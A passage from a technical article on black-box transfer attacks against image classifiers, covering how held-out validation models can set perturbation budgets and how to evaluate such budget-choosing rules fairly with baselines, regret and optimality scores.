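That is one half with a single validation network, a quarter with three and a ninth with eight. A low threshold nearly requires all the networks to fail. If the mean of three probabilities is below 0.01, each is below 0.03, and a network almost never predicts a class with a probability that low.

Attackers, though, use models that others have published rather than drawing them at random. These models often share training data and come in families with similar designs, and the target may belong to another family. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary vision transformers resisted transferred examples about as well as two convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples. If the validation models were all ordinary convolutional networks and the target were a vision transformer, the target would usually be the hardest to fool, and the guarantee would fail.

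The attacker also chooses a separate budget for every image, whereas an analyst fitting a curve chooses its degree once and uses it for all later data. The attacker checks every choice on the same few networks. If those networks are easier to fool than the target, the rule will tend to stop too soon across the whole set. Adding images makes the average result more precise but doesn't correct this error, because all the images share it.

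### What theory implies for a held-out check

Several researchers have tried to put the comparison on a mathematical footing by treating transfer as generalisation from some models to others. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, define the population risk of an altered image *x*′ as its expected loss over all the models that training might produce:

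$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for a model's weights, and a higher loss means a better attack. The attacker can't compute this average, and maximises the average loss over *N* source models instead. The transferability error is the loss that the attacker misses out on as a result:

$$\mathrm{TE}(x',\varepsilon) = \max_{\lVert x''-x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L_P(x'') \;-\; L_P(x')$$

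Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. When the *N* source models are independent and the loss is never more than β, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

$$\mathrm{TE}(x',\varepsilon) \;\le\; 4\,\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{36\,\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}}$$

The term 𝓡_N is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well images can match random patterns of success and failure. A coin flip for each source model decides whether an image should fool it. The complexity is high if almost every resulting pattern has some image that matches it. An attacker could then easily find an image that fools these *N* models and few others.

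More source models make both terms of the bound smaller, so attacking more of them together should improve transfer. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on three datasets of small images, success against a separately trained ResNet-18 rose as they attacked more networks together, up to 18. Holding out a network as a validation model therefore has a drawback, because it leaves the attacker one fewer to build the perturbation on.

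The bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee for attacks of this size. With a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 7.5 for three models and 4.6 for eight, although the error can't exceed 1. The term needs 171 models to fall below 1 and about 17,000 to fall to 0.1.

A held-out check needs fewer models, because the perturbation is already finished when the validation model sees it. The complexity term accounts for an attacker who searches for an image that suits these particular models, and no such search takes place on the validation model. It chooses from at most five images, all of which depend only on the original image and the training models. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then applies. To be 95% sure that the average of 1 − *p* over *m* independent validation networks overstates the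 population average by no more than *t* at any of *K* radii, it is enough that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{2t^2}$$

For five radii and *t* = 0.1, this comes to 231 networks. Covering 1,000 images at once raises the number only to 576, so the shortage of models is a bigger problem than the number of separate choices. With three networks and a single image, *t* is about 0.88. Even if all three networks gave the true class a probability near zero, the attacker could be sure only that the population average of 1 − *p* is above roughly 0.12. The chance of 1/(*m* + 1) is much more encouraging, but it is an average over images and possible draws of the networks, so it is not a guarantee for any particular image.

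Both calculations assume independent models, but Yao and colleagues argue that source models are not independent. Networks trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. Their full theorem includes a term that measures this dependence, and the bound loosens as the dependence grows. In their simplified example, adding models still shrinks the error towards the complexity term if the dependence grows more slowly than the number of models, but not if it grows in proportion. Eight similar networks may therefore reduce the error much less than eight independent ones.

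The theorem also assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the source models. Yao and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by defining the distribution broadly, for example as all models with a low error rate. This definition puts the target and the source models in the same population, but it doesn't make the attacker's models a fair sample of it.

Zheng and colleagues reject the assumption for pairs such as a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their bound adds a term for the discrepancy between the source and target populations, measured on examples that succeed against the source models. They note that nobody can compute this term without the target. This term matters most for a validation model, which also comes from the attacker's collection. Testing an image on the validation model helps show whether the perturbation has overfitted the training models, but it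 can't show how the target differs from the whole collection.

Their bound is no tighter in practice, because it contains a confidence term that grows with the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this term stays above 1 until the attacker has at least 26,000 source models. This figure assumes that the neighbourhood the bound considers around the adversarial example is as large as the perturbation budget.

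Both bounds take the radius as given, so neither helps to choose it. Yao and colleagues measure transferability error against the best possible example at the same radius, so the error could be zero at radius 4 even if no change that small could fool any model. The case for using a validation model to set the radius therefore has to come from experiments.

### Held-out models as a source of gradients

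Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, also set a model aside during the attack, but use it to shape the perturbation. Each iteration of their attack has four steps:

1. Draw several models at random from a pool, and set one of them aside.
2. Take a few steps against the average of the others, which gives a temporary image.
3. Compute the gradient of the model set aside at this temporary image, and take one step against that model.
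4. Add only this last step to the image from which the iteration began, and discard the rest of the temporary changes.

The purpose is to find changes that work on a new model after an attack on the others. If *J_f* is the loss on the average of the other models and *J_h* the loss on the one set aside, a first-order approximation gives

$$J_h\big(x + \alpha \nabla J_f(x)\big) \;\approx\; J_h(x) + \alpha\, \nabla J_f(x) \cdot \nabla J_h(x)$$

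The first term on the right is large when the image fools the held-out model. The second is large when the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, and a direction that different models share is more likely to work on the target too. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, adding this procedure to an existing attack raised the average success rate against six black-box models by 28.52%.

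The meta-gradient attack keeps the radius fixed, so it improves the direction of the change but does not determine its size. The attacker could not use the same pool to choose the size afterwards, because the attack draws new models at every iteration and nearly every model in the pool will have supplied gradients by the end of a full run. A low probability for the true class on one of these models would be little better evidence than a low probability on a training model.

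An attacker could still combine the two methods by running the meta-gradient attack at each radius of the stopping rule, as long as the attack's pool contains only training models.

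## Choosing the held-out models, the threshold and the radii

The attacker has to choose which source models to hold out, the threshold η and the list of radii without feedback from the target. They can only test how well attacks transfer between the source models.

### Scoring a division with the partition loss

Liu and colleagues compare divisions using a number they call the partition loss. The attacker runs a fixed-budget attack on each source model separately and records *w*ᵢⱼ, the share of examples built on model *i* that fool model *j*. For a set *T* of training models and a set *V* of validation models, the loss simplifies to

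$$\ell = \bar w_{TT} + \bar w_{VV} + 2\,\bar w_{TV}$$

Here *w̄*_TT is the average transfer success rate between different training models, *w̄*_VV is the same average between validation models, and *w̄*_TV is the average from training models to validation models. *w̄*_TV counts twice because the full definition includes it once for the training models and once for the validation models. A lower loss is better.

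Low transfer between the models in a group suggests that they have different weaknesses, so their average should represent a wider range of classifiers. Low transfer from the training models to the validation models makes the validation check more independent and keeps the attack from stopping too early.

In their 2021 workshop paper, Liu and colleagues give the transfer rates between ten networks under DTMI-FGSM. The table shows six of these networks as sources, and its last column is for Inception-ResNet-v2, the target Liu and colleagues used in their tests. ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

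| Built on | ViT-B | Swin-B | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-50 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Swin-B | 0.69 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.39 | 0.32 | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.86 | – | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.93 | – | 0.76 | 0.72 |
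| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |

Suppose the attacker trains on ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 and validates on ViT-B, Swin-B and ResNeXt-101. The six rates among the training models average 0.76, the six among the validation models average 0.52, and the nine from training to validation models average 0.47. The loss is

$$0.76 + 0.52 + 2 \times 0.47 = 2.22$$

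Swapping the roles leaves the two averages within groups unchanged. The average from training to validation models rises to 0.71, mainly because examples transfer more easily from vision transformers to convolutional networks than the other way. The loss becomes

$$0.52 + 0.76 + 2 \times 0.71 = 2.70$$

The calculation takes little compute. With six models, six attacks on a set of test images give 30 transfer rates, and comparing the 20 ways to choose three training models is then simple arithmetic. With 16 models, as many as the competition entry used, 16 attacks give 240 rates, which are enough to score all 12,870 ways to choose eight training models.

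### How well the loss predicts the score

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on these two divisions and a third. They also ran DTMI-FGSM with a fixed budget on the same training models.

| Training models | Validation models | Partition loss | Total score, fixed budget | Total score, stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | ViT-B, Swin-B, ResNeXt-101 | 2.22 | 8.66% | 11.6% |
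| Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, ResNet-50 | ViT-B, ResNeXt-50, Inception-v3 | 2.56 | 7.32% | 9.48% |
| ViT-B, Swin-B, ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 2.70 | 6.41% | 8.23% |

The attacker would get a total score of 11.6% if every image fooled the target at a radius of about 8.6, and 8.23% if every image did so at about 12.2. Liu and colleagues also tried every possible division of several pools of source models, which differed in size and membership. The correlation between loss and total score averaged about −0.82, so a low loss went with a high score quite consistently.

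However, all of these tests used the same target, Inception-ResNet-v2, and most of the difference between the three divisions seems to come from how effective their training models are for attacking it. The fixed-budget attack has no validation model, yet its scores rank the divisions in the same order. Its best and worst scores differ by 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the stopping rule.

The transfer rates support this. Examples built on ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 fool the target 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for ViT-B, Swin-B and ResNeXt-101. The order reverses when the target is ViT-S, a smaller vision transformer in the same set of ten networks. The first three then average 38% and the other three 63%. Choosing by partition loss would still select the first three for training, because the formula does not depend on the target.

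The loss also has no term for how strong the training models are. Yao and colleagues show why strength matters as well as diversity. For a squared-error loss, they split an example's expected loss over all plausible models into two parts:

$$L_P(x') = \big(\bar f(x') - y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Here *f̄* is the average prediction over those models. The first part is large when the example pushes the average prediction far from the truth, and the second is large when the models disagree. Yao and colleagues call this a trade-off, since an attacker can't maximise both at once. The partition loss rewards something like the second part but not the first. It favours training models whose examples transfer badly to the validation models, even if those examples transfer badly to every model.

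A source model's robustness is not an easy substitute for measuring how well its adversarial examples transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested this by ranking 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to a white-box attack and picking one at random from each tenth of the ranking. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a source model's robustness and the transfer of its examples ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the correlation was positive for some attacks and negative for others, so robustness is little help to an attacker in predicting transfer.

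A hard validation group can also make the loss misleadingly low. Examples built on the convolutional trio fool two adversarially trained networks in the set of ten only 26% of the time on average. Holding those two out would reduce the doubled term from 0.94 to 0.52. But if the validation models are rarely fooled, the attack will usually reach the largest radius, and the rule will behave much like a fixed budget.

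The loss is therefore most useful for rejecting divisions that put near-duplicate models on both sides. Adversarial examples made on either ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-50 fool the other more than 90% of the time, so holding out one while attacking the other provides little independent evidence. An attacker who expects a certain type of target should probably put some models of that type in each group.

Someone measuring the robustness of their own classifier has an advantage, because they can compare it directly with the source models. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing with more than two source models, including at least one very similar to the classifier and at least one very different. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs. This advice is about the models used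 to build attacks, but it also makes sense for a validation group, because including dissimilar networks guards against relying on one family's weaknesses.

### The price of holding models out

Each validation model could instead have supplied gradients. Liu and colleagues do not measure how much holding these models out weakens the attack, because their fixed-budget attack used the same three training models as the stopping rule, not all six source models. In the workshop paper, they find that adding one adversarially trained network to each of the training and validation groups raised the total score considerably, but the experiment doesn't show which addition helped.

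In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on 4 and 20 source models. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 16 against eight targets, four of which had defences.

| Attack | 4 source models | 20 source models |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Blurred gradients | 79.0% | 94.5% |
| Random resizing | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Changes to the image's frequencies | 92.6% | 97.7% |

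Extra models help a basic attack much more than a strong one, partly because the strong attacks have little room to improve at this radius. The gap could be wider at a radius of 4 or 8, where the stopping rule often stops.

Holding out even one model makes an attack less successful when there are only a few. Reducing a group of four ResNets to three lowered the momentum attack's average success rate from 73.3% to 68.1%, and reducing a group of four networks from different families to three lowered it from 78.5% to 73.2%. Three varied networks thus did about as well as four ResNets, so an attacker with several similar models can hold some out without losing much if the remaining group stays varied.

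Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, looked at larger groups, with up to 64 source classifiers. They used targeted attacks at a radius of 8/255 and found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of models, *n*:

$$\text{success rate} \approx a \log n + c$$

The constants *a* and *c* depend on the target and the attack. The same pattern appeared for untargeted attacks at 2/255, a radius small enough to keep the success rate from quickly reaching 100%. Under this law, going from 16 training models to 8 weakens the attack as much as going from 64 to 32, so the effect depends on the share of models held out, not their number.

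The benefit of a larger validation group is a lower chance of stopping too soon, which is 1/(*m* + 1) in the ideal case of *m* randomly drawn validation models. For an attacker with 16 source models, the two formulas give:

| Validation models | Training models | Loss of transfer, relative to halving the group | Chance of stopping too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.19 | 33% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.42 | 20% |
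| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 12 | 4 | 2.00 | 8% |

Going from 8 to 12 validation models doubles the loss of transfer but reduces the chance of stopping too soon by only about three percentage points. The competition entry's equal split was therefore a reasonable choice, though 12 training and 4 validation models might have worked as well. These figures are only a rough guide because published models are not random draws and the logarithmic law describes averages that vary a lot for small groups.

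The law also depends on how the attack combines gradients. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that simply averaging the gradients of many models makes them cancel out, so a plain momentum attack gains less from a large group of models than attacks designed to reduce this conflict. DTMI-FGSM also averages over its training models, so holding out half of a large group may weaken it less than the law predicts.

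With the stopping rule, some of the harm from building a perturbation on fewer models appears as larger perturbations instead of failures. At a given radius, such a perturbation is less likely to fool the validation model, so the attack more often goes on to the next radius.

An attacker can regain some of the lost variety by making several versions of the remaining training models. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues save a network's weights at intervals during training and attack the saved versions together. They discard versions with low accuracy and prefer those with the smallest gap between training and validation accuracy, because a large gap indicates overfitting.

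In their ImageNet tests at a radius of 16, a standard attack on four different networks fooled convolutional targets 52.4% of the time and vision transformers 37.6% of the time. An attack on checkpoints of a single ResNet-18 fooled the convolutional targets 89.1% of the time but the transformers only 33.3%. Adding checkpoints of a small vision transformer raised the two rates to 91.1% and 61.8%. Two architectures were enough to beat the four-network attack, which would leave other networks free for validation. But the attacker has to train the networks, since published models rarely come with their checkpoints. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints also made transfer worse.

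*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, found that variants made by randomly disabling parts of one network tend to do worse than other groups of models, largely because the variants are too alike. For the same reason, a checkpoint from a model's training run would make a poor validation model.

### Setting the threshold

A higher η makes the perturbations smaller, but fewer images fool the target. Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.9 and used the target's responses to pick the best one. They found that the best value changes with the division and can be higher when examples built on the training models transfer well to the target.

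The transfer rates above may explain why the threshold depends on which models are held out. Examples built on the convolutional trio fool the target 73% of the time on average, but fool ViT-B, Swin-B and ResNeXt-101 only 47% of the time. The target has often failed already when those three validation models begin to lose confidence, so a high threshold is safe enough. When the two sets of models swap roles, examples fool the validation models 71% of the time and the target 59%. The validation models now tend to fail first, so the attacker needs a lower threshold.

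The attacker can't measure that difference without the target, but can rehearse with a source model in its place:

1. Choose one source model as a pretend target and divide the others into training and validation models.
2. Run the attack at every radius without stopping early, and save each image along with the validation model's probability for the true class.
3. For each candidate η, find where the rule would have stopped, and score the resulting images on the pretend target.
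4. Repeat with each of the other source models as the pretend target.
5. Choose the η with the best average score, or the one whose worst score is highest.

The attacker can use the same runs for every threshold η, because the image at each radius depends on the training models and not on η. With six source models, five radii and ten steps per run, the rehearsal takes 300 gradient steps per image, compared with at most 50 for the attack itself.

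If the best threshold is similar for all the pretend targets, the attacker can be fairly confident in it. If it varies widely, a low value is safer, because stopping too soon loses the whole reward. The rehearsal doesn't account for a target unlike any of the source models. It also uses slightly smaller groups than the real attack, which may shift the best threshold a little.

The 2021 competition also let teams compare settings before the final. Chen and colleagues scored entries in two preliminary stages, with different images and target models in each. The first stage used EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v4, and the second used three larger networks, including a vision transformer. The winning team's final entry had η = 0.01. This is a sensible starting point for someone with a similarly large and varied collection of models, but it came from a contest that used human judges'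 scores for image quality instead of the 1/ε reward.

Under the 1/ε reward, stopping at a larger radius requires a higher chance of success. If the next radius on the default list is sure to work, the attacker needs a chance above 50% to stop at 4, 67% at 8, 75% at 12 and 80% at 16. A single threshold can't match this increase unless the same validation probability happens to mean a higher chance of success at larger radii. A threshold that falls as the radius grows might do better, and the attacker could test that in the same rehearsal without any extra attack runs.

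The effect of η also depends on how the attacker averages several validation models. Suppose three two-class networks assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9 to the true class. The mean probability is 0.30, so with η = 0.1 the attack continues. If the attacker instead averages the networks' scores and converts that average to a probability, the result is about 0.02, and the attack stops even though one network still assigns 0.9 to the true class. Averaging probabilities is the more cautious choice here, and a threshold tuned for one method may not suit the other.

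### Spacing the radii

The default radii run from 4 to 20 in steps of 4, while Liu and colleagues' competition entry used 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64. The table shows which radius an image would get from each list, depending on the radius it needs, assuming the rule stops at the first listed radius that fools the target.

| Radius needed | Five even radii | Competition list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, after 1 run | 4, after 1 run |
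| 5 | 8, after 2 runs | 6, after 2 runs |
| 7 | 8, after 2 runs | 8, after 3 runs |
| 9 | 12, after 3 runs | 12, after 4 runs |
| 17 | 20, after 5 runs | 32, after 6 runs |
| 25 | fails at 20, after 5 runs | 32, after 6 runs |

Evenly spaced radii can add up to 4 levels to any image's perturbation. That nearly doubles the perturbation for an image that needs just over 4, but adds only about a quarter for one that needs just over 16. The competition's list of radii is finer between 4 and 8, where small differences matter most under a 1/ε reward, and much coarser above 16.

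Neither list includes a radius below 4. An image that needs a change of only 1 level therefore gets four times the necessary change, and its reward is 0.25 instead of 1. Adding radii of 1 and 2 would fix this but require two more runs for every image that needs a larger radius, so it is worthwhile only if many images transfer at those small radii.

If the radii needed were spread evenly between 0 and 20, the default list would overshoot by 2 levels on average and take 3 runs per image. Ten even radii would halve the overshoot and take 5.5 runs. To limit the overshoot to the same factor ρ at every size, the attacker can instead make each radius ρ times the one before. Covering the range from ε_min to ε_max then takes

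$$K = 1 + \frac{\ln(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\min})}{\ln \rho}$$

radii, rounded up. From 4 to 64, this comes to 5 radii if the attacker accepts up to a doubling, 9 for an overshoot of at most 41%, and 14 for at most 25%.

A finer list of radii also changes the attack. Each run starts from the previous image, so an image that reaches radius 20 has been through 50 gradient steps with five radii and 100 with ten. More steps do not always help. Liu and Wang found that a much longer attack on one source model transferred less well. Rounding up to the next radius also often moves the image a little further past the target's boundary, which gives some accidental protection against stopping too soon, and finer spacing reduces that protection. An attacker who changes the spacing should therefore test the threshold again.

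The largest radius matters most for hard images, because the rule returns the last image even if it doesn't fool the validation model. In the competition, a successful image earned points for its quality if people judged that its meaning had not changed, and a failed image earned nothing. A noisy but successful image at radius 64 could therefore still earn points. Someone testing robustness within a limit of 16/255 has no use for the last two radii on that list.

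Large gaps between the larger radii can greatly reduce the reward when the validation model is harder to fool than the target. Suppose an image fools the target at radius 16, but the validation model gives the true class a probability of 0.02. With η = 0.01, the attack continues. On the default list, the radius rises to 20 and the image's reward falls by a fifth, while on the competition list, the radius rises to 32 and the reward falls by half.

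## How to test a budget-choosing rule fairly

A rehearsal on pretend targets gives the attacker a threshold η, but the best rehearsal score is a poor estimate of how the rule will do against a new target, because the attacker chose η to make that score high. A fair test therefore needs a third group of models, separate from the training and validation models, to serve as targets that haven't influenced any setting. The settings include η, the list of radii, the number of steps, how the source models are divided and how the validation models are averaged. A pretend target that helped choose any of these counts as one of the attacker's own models and can't be used in the test.

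The groups should also not contain near-duplicates of each other's models. A test with ResNet-50 as the validation model and ResNeXt-50 as the target, for example, would make almost any stopping rule look good. The targets should include at least one family of networks absent from the source models, with separate results for each family.

The targets should also classify the unaltered test images correctly. Otherwise, an image the target already misclassifies counts as a success at the smallest radius. Inception-ResNet-v2 misclassifies about 20% of the full ImageNet validation set. At radius 4, those errors alone would add 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points, to a total score that is usually around 10%. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because the network's accuracy on their 1,000 test images is 99.9%.

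### How tuning on the target inflates the score

Part of the inflation comes from chance in which images are sampled. Suppose twenty thresholds are equally good, each with a true total score of 8.0%, and the reward varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.08. On 100 images, the standard error of each measured score is 0.8 points. If the twenty errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average, so the tester would report about 9.5%. The real inflation is smaller because thresholds tested on the same images share much of their error. With 1,000 images, the inflation is less than half a point.

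The rest comes from the target itself, and more images do not reduce it. These invented total scores are for three thresholds and four targets, measured on so many images that luck plays no part:

| Threshold | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.0% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

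A tester who has only target A would choose a threshold of 0.1 and report 9.5%, but that threshold averages 6.5% on the other three targets. Testing on all four doesn't fix this if the tester picks the best threshold for each, because the average is then 8.8%, which no single threshold reaches. Choosing each target's threshold from the results on the other three instead gives 8.0%, 8.0%, 7.0% and 6.5%, an average of 7.4%. A fixed-budget attack that scores 8.0% would lose to the 8.8% average but beat the 7.4% one.

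Statisticians call this problem selection bias. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured it on thirteen standard datasets, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. They estimated its error by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Tuning the settings once beforehand on all the data gave a lower estimated error on every dataset than tuning them again in each round. On breast cancer data, the two estimates were 26.3% and 27.5%. That gap of 1.2 percentage points is larger than the difference of about 0.2 points among three classifiers they tested on the same data without this bias.

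Giving every method the same unfair advantage does not cancel the bias, because some methods can benefit more than others. Cawley and Talbot tested a common shortcut that reuses the median settings from the first five splits of the data. It favoured one classifier significantly more than another on five of the thirteen datasets. In a transfer test, tuning on the target probably helps the stopping rule more than it helps a fixed-budget attack, whose main setting is the radius.

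Their remedy is to treat tuning as part of the method and repeat it in every trial. For a transfer test, this means holding out each target in turn and choosing all the settings again without it.

Even honest tuning can overfit. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned classifiers on 1,000 synthetic samples of 64 points each. The cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, but the average true error began to rise after 30 to 40 rounds. An attacker with five pretend targets could overfit in the same way by trying hundreds of combinations of thresholds and radii, so it is safer to try a few widely spaced values.

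### Choosing the number of steps from other images

The number of attack steps needs the same care, because transfer often peaks before the last step. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) reports this for a momentum attack run for many steps. Comparing all attacks at the same number of steps can therefore favour whichever attack peaks near that number.

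Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each attack for 100 steps and chose the step for each image by a leave-one-out procedure. For image *i*, they take the step at which the attack fools the target on the largest share of the other images:

$$t_i^* = \arg\max_t \; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\{\hat g(x_j^t) \neq y_j\}$$

Here *x*ⱼᵗ is the adversarial version of image *j* after *t* steps, and ĝ gives the target's label. The procedure therefore needs the target's predictions, up to 100,000 of them for 1,000 images and 100 steps.

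Leaving out image *i* keeps that image's own result from influencing the choice of step, but the step is still tuned to this particular target. The procedure also does little to adapt the attack to each image. Removing one image in 1,000 changes the success rate at any step by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so nearly every image gets the same step.

This is a reasonable way to compare attacks at their best lengths, but an attacker without access to the target should expect lower success rates. Such an attacker could hold out models instead of images, treat each held-out model as the target, and choose the step that works best on average across them.

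### Baselines with the same resources

The simplest baseline is a fixed-budget attack on the same training models. It should also use as many gradient steps as the stopping rule, which can take up to 50, while a single run of DTMI-FGSM takes only ten. The cleanest way to match them is to run the rule's whole sequence on every image without stopping, save the result at each radius, and use the saved images at one common radius as the baseline. The two methods then differ only in how they choose the radius. The tester should choose the common radius by rehearsal, as with η.

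A second baseline is a fixed-budget attack on all the source models, including those the rule holds out for validation. An attacker who doesn't need a validation model has no reason to leave any of them out of the attack. If the rule beats the first baseline but not the second, it chooses budgets well, but the attacker would do better to attack every model with one fixed budget.

Two controls that take little compute help explain a good result. One shuffles the rule's radii at random among the images, which keeps the average radius the same but breaks any match between a radius and its image. The other sets each radius from the ratio of the two highest class probabilities on the unaltered photograph, which Ozbulak and colleagues found to be related to the change an image needs. If the rule does no better than this second control, the validation model adds little to what those two probabilities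 already provide.

All the methods should use the same code for the underlying attack, because different implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of white-box attacks, compared 102 implementations, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On a scale where 100% means matching the best result found for every image, the APGD attack averaged 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in one software library. The library restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations.

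### Regret against an oracle

The baselines show whether the rule is better than simpler methods, but not how much room is left. For that, the tester needs an oracle, an imaginary attacker who has the same saved images and knows the smallest listed radius at which each one fools the target. Call this radius *r*ᵢ and the radius at which the rule stops *s*ᵢ. The rule's regret is the oracle's total score minus its own, and it has two parts:

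$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s_i < r_i}\frac{1}{r_i}}_{\text{stopping too early}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s_i > r_i}\left(\frac{1}{r_i} - \frac{u_i}{s_i}\right)}_{\text{overspending}}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is 1 if the image at *s*ᵢ fools the target and 0 if it doesn't, even if the image fooled the target at a smaller radius. If no listed radius works, even the oracle scores zero, so 1/*r*ᵢ counts as zero and the image adds no regret.

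Take five invented images and the default radii, and assume that an image which fools the target at one radius also does so at every larger one:

| Image | Smallest radius that works | Rule stops at | Oracle's reward | Rule's reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125, overspending |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063, too early |
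| 4 | 12 | 16 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.021, overspending |
| 5 | none | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle's total score is 0.104 and the rule's is 0.063, so the regret is 0.042 after rounding. Of this, 0.029 comes from choosing too large a budget and 0.013 from stopping too early. A lower threshold would tend to reduce the regret from stopping too early and increase the regret from choosing too large a budget.

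Most of the regret comes from the first image, where the rule used 8 levels instead of 4. The failure on the third image adds half as much regret, because under the 1/ε reward even the oracle's reward is small on an image that needs a radius of 16. The tester should therefore also count the images in each group. Here, the rule fooled the target on three of the four images on which the attack could have succeeded.

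This regret doesn't include the loss from holding models out, since the oracle, like the rule, uses images built only on the training models. The attacker incurs that loss even with perfect radii, and it equals the difference between this oracle's score and the score of a second oracle that uses images built on all the source models.

### Measuring every size at once

Regret and total score both depend on the reward. In the example, a fixed radius of 4, 8, 12 or 16 fools the target on one, two, three or four images respectively, but all four have the same total score of 0.050. A curve of the target's accuracy against perturbation size shows these differences. At each size ε, it gives the share of images the target still gets right when only changes of at most ε count. A better attack pushes the curve down and to the left.

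Cinà and colleagues turn this curve into an optimality score. They first build a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. They then compare areas:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ(0) is the target's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the size at which the reference curve reaches zero. *A*_attack and *A*_best are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve between 0 and ε₀. The score is 1 if the attack matches the best change for every image, and 0 if it never succeeds below ε₀. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality, and they call its average over several models global optimality.

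The score needs some changes for transfer attacks. Wu and colleagues build the reference curve only from attacks that use the same source model. Including white-box attacks on the target would set a standard that no choice of radius could meet.

The tester also has to set ε₀ by hand, because some images never transfer and the reference curve may never reach zero.

Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest radius at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds on each image. This is legitimate with white-box access, but in a transfer test the search would use the target and turn the fixed-budget attack into the oracle. Each method should submit one image per photograph, chosen without using the target, and if that image doesn't fool the target, it should count as a failure at every perturbation size. Wu and colleagues' version of Liu and colleagues' method does use the target to choose the image,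 since it keeps the smallest change that fools the target.

With one submitted image per photograph, the optimality score is a total score with a different reward. An image that fools the target at radius *s* adds ε₀ − *s* to the numerator, and a failed image adds nothing. Going from 4 to 8 then costs as much as going from 16 to 20, while under the 1/ε reward it costs ten times as much. For the five images, with the oracle as the reference, the results are:

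| Method | Images that fool the target | Total score | Optimality, ε₀ = 20 | Optimality, ε₀ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 4 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fixed radius of 8 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Fixed radius of 12 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Fixed radius of 16 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Rule's radii, shuffled (average) | 3 | 0.048 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Stopping rule | 3 | 0.063 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
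| Oracle | 4 | 0.104 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

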